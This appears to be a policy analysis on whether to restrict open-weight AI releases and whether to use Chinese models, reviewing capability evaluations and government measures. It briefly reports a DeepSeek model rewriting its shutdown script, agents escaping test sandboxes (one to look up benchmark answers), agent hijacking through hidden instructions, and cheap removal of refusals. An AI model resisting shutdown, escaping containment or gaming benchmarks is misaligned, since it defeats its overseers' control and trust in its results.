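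It is less likely that every developer would stop publishing at once. Each one that closes its models leaves more users for those that stay open, which makes publishing more rewarding. Nvidia and Amazon can also continue without earning much from their models. But they only need models good enough to sell chips and hosting, and Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models in December. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all stopped publishing, open-weight models would probably keep improving but trail the leading models by more.

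Developers could also keep publishing everything but wait longer before doing so. If Moonshot had waited 100 days instead of 12 to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model would have been 152 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, instead of 64. RedMonk suggests watching whether Chinese developers' delays grow.

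## The argument for restricting releases, premise by premise

Developers sometimes hold back weights to make more money. The argument for restricting releases is about safety, and it is most defensible when it covers only the few models with dangerous abilities. It has five premises:

1. Some models can help people cause serious harm.
2. Nobody can undo the publication of weights, and people who download them can remove the safeguards.
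3. Publishing such a model adds a lot to the harm that existing tools and closed models already make possible.
4. A restriction would keep the model from many of the people who would misuse it.
5. The benefits lost would be smaller than the harm avoided.

The harm that a release adds is its marginal risk. If M is the expected size of that harm, a is the fraction of it that a restriction would prevent, and B is the value of the benefits lost, the restriction is worthwhile when

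aM > B

A rare disaster can account for most of M. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in damage adds as much to M as a certain loss of $10 billion. People who agree about everyday misuse can therefore still disagree about M if they assign different odds to a disaster that has never happened.

### Whether models can help people cause serious harm

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which usually require someone with ten years' experience. It also has them attack simulated company networks without human help. One of these attacks involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

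In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In AISI's internal tests of models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

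In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. Both estimates are longer than the roughly three months Raschka found for general ability in December.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, apparently on the same network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial access.

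In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The biological evidence is less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and solving problems in laboratory work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the models help non-experts succeed at lab work previously out of their reach. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

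The best objection is that these tests leave out much of what stops real attackers. AISI's test networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts inside the network. A biological attack also takes materials, equipment and manual skill that a model can't supply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

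They replied that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when AI abilities are growing this fast. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. For cyberattacks, the Firefox result and documented criminal use of AI are enough to support the premise. For biology, the evidence shows that models can give expert help, but not that this help would be enough for an attack.

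### Whether publication is irreversible

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Removing the remaining safeguards is cheap, and some models have few to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

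In a test by the consultancy Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those filters run on the provider's machines, so people who download the weights don't get them.

Licences offer little protection either. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. They also warn that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

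Closed models have failed too. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. But the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, Moonshot could try to correct the behaviour in the next version, but not in copies that people had already downloaded.

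Another objection is that the largest open-weight models need so much hardware that most people will use them through a host, which can monitor its customers. However, an attacker needs only one careless host, and dangerous models aren't always large. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test, although it activates far fewer parameters at a time.

Few people on either side dispute that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A model's knowledge of software flaws becomes less useful as people install fixes, while its biological knowledge stays useful for much longer.

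### Whether the marginal risk is large

Marginal risk depends on what an attacker could use instead. GLM-5.3 may be of little help to an intelligence agency with skilled programmers but a lot of help to a less skilled criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI would block. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close accounts, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America. An open-weight model six months behind the closed ones may be the strongest available to people who can't get past such screening.

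Low prices add to the risk because an attacker can afford more attempts. A 100-million-token attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After DeepSeek raised its price in August, the same attack with V4 Pro would have cost at most about $14.

Critics answer that open-weight models are still much weaker at hacking than closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that "the alarm may exceed the threat". It cites Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, where the most severe outcome is making a target computer run any code the attacker chooses. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable proprietary models did so on an average of 20.

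That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the testers had switched off the proprietary models' safeguards and an ordinary customer would not get the same help from them. It also went out of date quickly. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro solved 81% three months later.

If closed providers would block an attacker, the best baseline for judging a new release is the strongest open-weight model already available. Many releases add almost no risk by that comparison, but small additions can build up. Five releases in a row that each raise the best open-weight hacking score by five percentage points would raise it by 25 points in total, even though each looks minor next to the last. The marginal risk is probably large for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability and small for later models that only match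 it.

### Whether a restriction would reduce access

Very few companies can train a leading model, so a restriction would need to cover only a handful of developers. Even a temporary restriction could help. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools.

Restricting a single developer would not delay open-weight models by much. If Moonshot had never published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo or a stronger model would have led the open-weight field in early December. On Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model would then have been at most 84 days further behind.

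The main objection is that a national restriction doesn't bind developers abroad. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI. Copies of existing models would also stay in circulation. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have concluded that AI's hacking abilities can no longer be confined to well-meaning users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

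Supporters of restrictions can reply that China may not keep publishing everything. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Three of the leading Chinese developers have also adopted their own limits or delays.

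The availability of other models is a weaker objection to restricting releases than it first seems, because legitimate users can switch to them too. If everyone can move to an equally good foreign model, a restriction prevents little harm but also sacrifices little benefit. It does real damage when attackers switch and legitimate users don't. Suppose a law forbids companies to use a foreign model that anyone can download, and it stops half of the legitimate use but only a tenth of the misuse. The law is then worthwhile only if the model's total harm is more than five times its total benefit.

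Restrictions on publication are easier to defend than bans on use, because they withhold the weights from attackers as well as honest users. Such restrictions would reduce access substantially only if the leading developers in both the United States and China accepted them.

### Whether the lost benefits are smaller

Open-weight models bring benefits in at least four areas.

**Defence.** A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own code, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The defender still has to write a fix and get users to install it, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked before that process was complete. Better tools for both sides may therefore help attackers more at first, especially against organisations that update slowly.

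Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. AISI says this includes work by its Model Transparency team. The developer of a closed model could share the weights privately with approved researchers, but the developer would then choose who gets to study the model.

Open-weight models increase competition by giving customers cheaper options and a way to leave a supplier. There is little evidence of their total value. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software eventually adds about 2.2% to national GDPs. That estimate covers decades of ordinary software, so it is weak evidence of the cost of withholding a few AI models.

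**Dispersal of power.** *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. If nobody published strong models, a few companies and governments would decide who could use them and for what. Publishing weights spreads only part of this power, because running the largest models also requires many chips.

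Supporters of restrictions can answer that the benefits of a release should face the same marginal test as its risks. Withholding one dangerous model leaves all the earlier ones available. A company that uses Qwen for translation would lose nothing, and most researchers could continue with a slightly weaker model. This is a good answer for research and for competition in everyday work.

It is less convincing for defence, where the most dangerous model may also be the most useful. It hardly addresses the concentration of power, since a permanent restriction at the frontier would keep the strongest models in few hands even if many older ones were freely available. There is no accepted way to weigh that loss, so people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

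### Moonshot's test of a safer release

Removing a dangerous skill from a model before publication would reduce M while keeping most of B. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a comparison of the model with and without the change.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily during post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The versions trained with and without the security content then tried to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on and up to three attempts per task.

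The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Filtering the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the full-data version had gained over K3. Much of the skill seems to come from being good at programming in general, which no developer wants to remove.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

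*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by nearly five points without the removal, but instead scored nearly five points below it, so by this measure its release added little to what attackers could already download.

This is a single comparison on the developer's own test, and it covers the model as Moonshot released it, not modified copies. It is still useful because it separates the effect of the data from everything else that changed between versions. The result suggests that filtering can slow the spread of hacking skills but can't by itself make a strong coding model safe to publish. Filtering might work better for biology, where less of the dangerous knowledge comes with general skills.

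### Staged release, testing and thresholds

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only if they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the American government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

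**Staged release** means widening access in steps, for example from selected testers to a paid service and then to public weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. In August 2026 Zhipu sold access to GLM-5.3 but delayed the weights while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). By late September people could download the model, and Anthropic was arguing that it posed a major cyberattack risk.

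**Testing before release** makes the delay more useful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that was already on sale but whose weights had not yet been published. The agencies had only eleven days between the start of sales and the release of the weights, which Moonshot published on schedule. A test like this can warn defenders, but it prevents harm directly only if a bad result would stop or change the release.

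**Capability thresholds** settle in advance what a bad result is. DeepSeek published such a policy on 3 December 2026. It requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, and it tests models intended for publication without the filters that protect the online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk:

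| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against fixed red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

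The levels are based on marginal risk, so a model gets closer scrutiny when it would add to what people can already download. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro would be at L1, while the unfiltered version would have been at L2 or above.

The drawback of relative levels is that they rise with the market. If another company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one under its lightest rules. The red lines are meant to be fixed limits, but models are checked against them in detail only from L2 up. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

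### Which premise each side rejects

Opponents of restrictions don't all make the same argument. The table gives the premise that each position most directly challenges.

| Position | Premise it challenges |
|---|---|
| *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*: early tests suggest that the alarm is overdone | The marginal risk is large |
| Moonshot: open weights are acceptable if they stay behind the closed frontier | The marginal risk is large |
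| Risky Business: AI's hacking abilities have already spread too far | A restriction would reduce access |
| Hedlin: without safer American models, the US would cede the field to China | A restriction would reduce access |
| Seger: open models prevent a concentration of power | The lost benefits are smaller than the harm avoided |

People who consider open-weight models dangerous don't necessarily want to ban them. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the company he runs, had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent that, since such a government could keep its best model secret.

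danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, raises a different objection, which is that restrictions on open weights are aimed at the wrong target. The post argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. The leading closed labs are much closer to this, because they have stronger models and far more computing power. The argument may be right about which danger is more urgent, but it leaves the case about hacking and biological misuse largely untouched, since a model can help an attacker without being able to improve itself.

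Many of these positions fit the business interests of the people and companies that hold them. Anthropic sells closed models, Moonshot publishes open ones, and danielms works for a company that hosts open models. Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips they run on.

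## Security and dependence concerns about Chinese models

Whether developers should publish powerful models is a separate question from whether companies outside China should use Chinese ones, but people often treat them as one because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Only the first question applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is an American open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, so only the second applies to it. The two questions also call for different remedies. Criminals could still download Kimi K3 even if every American company stopped using it, and withholding K3's weights would not have prevented American companies from sending their customers' data to Moonshot's API.

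### Four concerns and what self-hosting changes

The main objections to using a Chinese model are about where the data goes, whether the answers are slanted, whether the model behaves securely, and whether the customer comes to depend on the supplier. How much each objection applies depends on who runs the model.

| Concern | Chinese developer's own service | American host | The company's own servers |
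|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Applies in full | Largely removed | Largely removed |
| Censored or slanted answers | From the model and any filters around it | From the model | From the model, unless further training removes them |
| Insecure or manipulated behaviour | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Dependence on the supplier | The developer can change the price, version or access | The customer can change hosts, but the licence may limit who can be one | The existing copy keeps working, but better versions may not follow |

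Much of the alarm about data concerns the Chinese developers' own services. A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described DeepSeek's website and app as a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans, according to CyberScoop. This concern does not apply to a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in the United States. The committee later accepted, in November 2026, that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

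A file of weights can't contact anyone by itself. But if a company builds an agent on it and gives the agent email and internet access, an attacker could trick the agent into sending out files. Some of the data risk therefore remains as a security risk, whoever the attacker is.

### What the official tests found

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published its first comparison in September 2025, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing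 emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested it with attacks hidden in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 published attacks for each model, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the tasks that asked an agent to develop an exploit. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's security from its country of origin or from tests of older models.

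Censorship varies by language. In November 2025, CAISI measured the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with when asked about related subjects. It averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and was very low in Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese-language news service might encounter the problem every day, but a company that summarises English support calls rarely would.

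CAISI also measured the ability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. Hacking counts for a fifth of the total, which is a weakness because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's only hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

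The most recent tests mainly cover hacking. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, because the way K3 was hosted limited what they could run. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. (They work for Anthropic, a competitor. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, now calls the centre CAISSI.)

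These hacking results matter for the debate over publishing weights, but a bank can learn very little from them about whether K3 would be safe for answering customers' questions. A more relevant finding for the bank is that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in October tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

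CAISI's security comparisons don't isolate the effect of Chinese origin. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers but used the American models through their developers' services, with filters switched on. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between hosting GLM-5.2 and buying Claude. But an American open-weight model would also come without those filters, so part of the difference may be due to open weights rather than Chinese origin. The 2025 test included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives only averages for the American models. In the same summary, NIST also reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones, but doesn't give the numbers.

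The 2025 announcement was openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in it that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has since published results that favour Chinese models, which makes its work harder to dismiss as advocacy. Besides GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, it found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

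### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees added the food delivery company DoorDash in July.

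All three companies provided documents and briefed staff. The committees also held closed-door roundtables, received classified briefings and consulted developers of leading AI models, some of whom may compete with the Chinese companies. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex that outsiders can't check. The report calls its three company cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreements with any Chinese developers and has not paid any.

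Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model it sells under its own name in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, also without paying them. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so the total could have been as low as $125,000. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

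These company accounts are the best-documented part of the report, and its wider findings depend more on inference. The table draws on the report and on Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

| Finding | Evidence cited | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track | The three companies; Chinese models' 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year | How common such use is across the economy |
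| Price, customisation and strong performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive open alternative | The companies' accounts; a ranking that placed the best American open-weight model tenth | Whether the lack will last |
| Much of China's progress relies on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data | An advisory from three US agencies; a Forbes report of about $500 million a year in data sales | How much of the progress distillation explains |
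| Publishing weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence, and developers have begun to cash in | Government directives, state funding and stricter licences | Whether developers publish for the state's reasons or their own |
| Risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave | Tests of GLM-5.3; research on insecure code; military tenders | How often these problems affect ordinary business use |

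The second finding was soon outdated. Eleven days after the report came out, Amazon released Ergo, which scored within 14 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

For the fourth finding, the committees quote an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. These quotations are good evidence of what parts of the Chinese state want, but weaker evidence of why Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a particular model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found a wide range of actors with different commercial strategies. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights four days before the report came out. That doesn't fit a policy of spreading the best models as widely as possible, though it does fit the committees'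 warning that the generous terms won't last.

The evidence for the fifth finding mixes the debate over using Chinese models with the debate over releasing model weights. The chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule against banks using DeepSeek would not have protected them. The report also says that testers cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, which also concerns what attackers can do with published weights.

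The military tenders are weak evidence against the models. One, from July, required that a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility use DeepSeek. Another called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The tenders show that the army finds these models useful, but not that it can influence copies in America. Chinese military researchers have allegedly used Meta's Llama as well.

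The research on insecure code bears more directly on companies that use the models. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Running such a model on a company's own servers would not fix this. The flaw could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects rather than sabotage. But a model could also contain a planted weakness that appears only in response to a rare trigger, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. Reviewing the code a model writes and limiting what its agents can access would help in either case.

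The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups: building American alternatives, identifying which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. The committees want to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow waivers, from federal systems and contract work. They also propose a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The Cursor case supports these two proposals most directly, since customers can't weigh the risks of a model they don't know they are using.

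Bot Mutiny, which read roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law. None of the companies immediately answered a request for comment for Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In August, Chinese industry experts had called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026).

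### The distillation allegations

Distillation is routine when the original model's owner agrees, as with Google's Gemma. Chinese developers are accused of doing it secretly, using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. In an earlier report, the Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported.

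The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns and that the Chinese government probably knew.

Account records can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not how much a model learned from them. For example, the White House alleges that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before K3 went on sale, three in June and fifteen in July after the suspension ended. Its answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but they can't easily explain the much longer work before that. Older Claude models could have contributed for longer.

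Distillation is mainly a grievance of the American developers, and it doesn't by itself make a model less safe for the companies that use it. But if the committees are right about how much Chinese developers rely on American models, blocking the fake accounts would slow future Chinese releases, which would affect those companies too.

### Whether open weights create dependence or reduce it

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI models could be even harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, as Anysphere did.

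The counterargument is that nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. When DeepSeek raised its API prices in August, customers had to pay more or leave, but companies running V4 Pro on their own machines still paid DeepSeek nothing. Having a downloaded model also protects users from American government orders, such as the one that suspended Claude Fable 5. For a business in Brazil or India, holding Chinese weights may well create less dependence than renting an American model.

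But a downloaded copy soon falls behind newer models, so a company may still depend on the developer for updates. Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to its leading models, according to a CNBC story cited in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If Beijing had imposed those limits in early December, users of Kimi K3.1 Pro could have kept that model or switched to the slightly weaker Ergo. They would have lost little at first, but more over time if Chinese models had kept improving faster than the alternatives.

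The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives China leverage even if Beijing takes no action, because it builds Chinese ideology and security flaws into foreign systems. *Two Loops* (2026), by the congressional advisory commission USCC, adds that adoption helps developers improve their models, which leads to further adoption. This feedback loop should be much weaker for self-hosted models, since Alibaba, for example, can't see how Airbnb's guests respond to Qwen.

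A supplier's leverage also depends on how quickly its customers could leave. DoorDash's answers suggest that most of its uses give a Chinese developer almost no leverage, except where a model is built deep into other systems. Even then, a company can reduce the risk by testing a replacement before it needs one.

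## What governments have done and proposed

Governments have started to limit companies' freedom to decide for themselves whether to use Chinese models, and some have considered limiting what developers may publish. The strictest measures are still proposals. In mid-October 2026, private companies in the United States could still legally use Chinese open-weight models, and Amazon needed no licence to publish Ergo in December.

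American policy was permissive at first. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised President Biden to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict their availability. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but wanted the government to be ready to act if the risks grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to encourage open models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Both documents appeared before open-weight models could carry out a large part of a network attack on their own.

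| What it acts on | Measure | Who is bound | Does it work on weights already public? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | US testing before release | American developers that volunteer | No | White House showed it to developers on 4 August 2026 |
| Publication | EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | It binds the developer, but copies remain | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
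| Publication | Chinese limits on overseas access | Chinese developers | No | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Hosting | US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | No | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| Hosting and private use | US sanctions on Chinese developers | Americans who deal with them | Partly | Threatened in July; none by mid-October |
| Government purchase | Two US bills against Chinese models | Federal agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers | Yes | Not law in mid-October |
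| Supply of alternatives | US bill to promote American open models | Apparently no private user | Not applicable | Advancing in Congress in early September |
| Supply of alternatives | Antitrust safe harbour | AI labs that accept the terms | No | Think-tank proposal of October 2026 |
| Supply of Chinese models | US rule on remote access to chips | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | No | In force since 19 November 2026 |

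### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their systems early.

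Developers take part voluntarily. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but that clause covers only one section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for Claude Fable 5, so the administration evidently thought it had other ways to stop a release.

The White House showed the leading developers its testing framework on 4 August and does not plan to publish it. According to unnamed sources in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government may review them later if their abilities increase sharply.

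The exemption looks backwards, because testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. It probably makes little difference for now, since even Ergo, which trailed the closed frontier by about six months, might not have met the hacking threshold. The framework's more serious gap is that it doesn't cover Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

Government testing before launch could slightly help open-weight models compete. If testing delayed every closed model by 30 days and open-weight developers kept to their own schedules, open-weight models would lag closed ones by about two months instead of about three. The effect would be smaller if the government tested models while the labs were still preparing to launch them.

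### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of open models get a partial exemption. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Open-model developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

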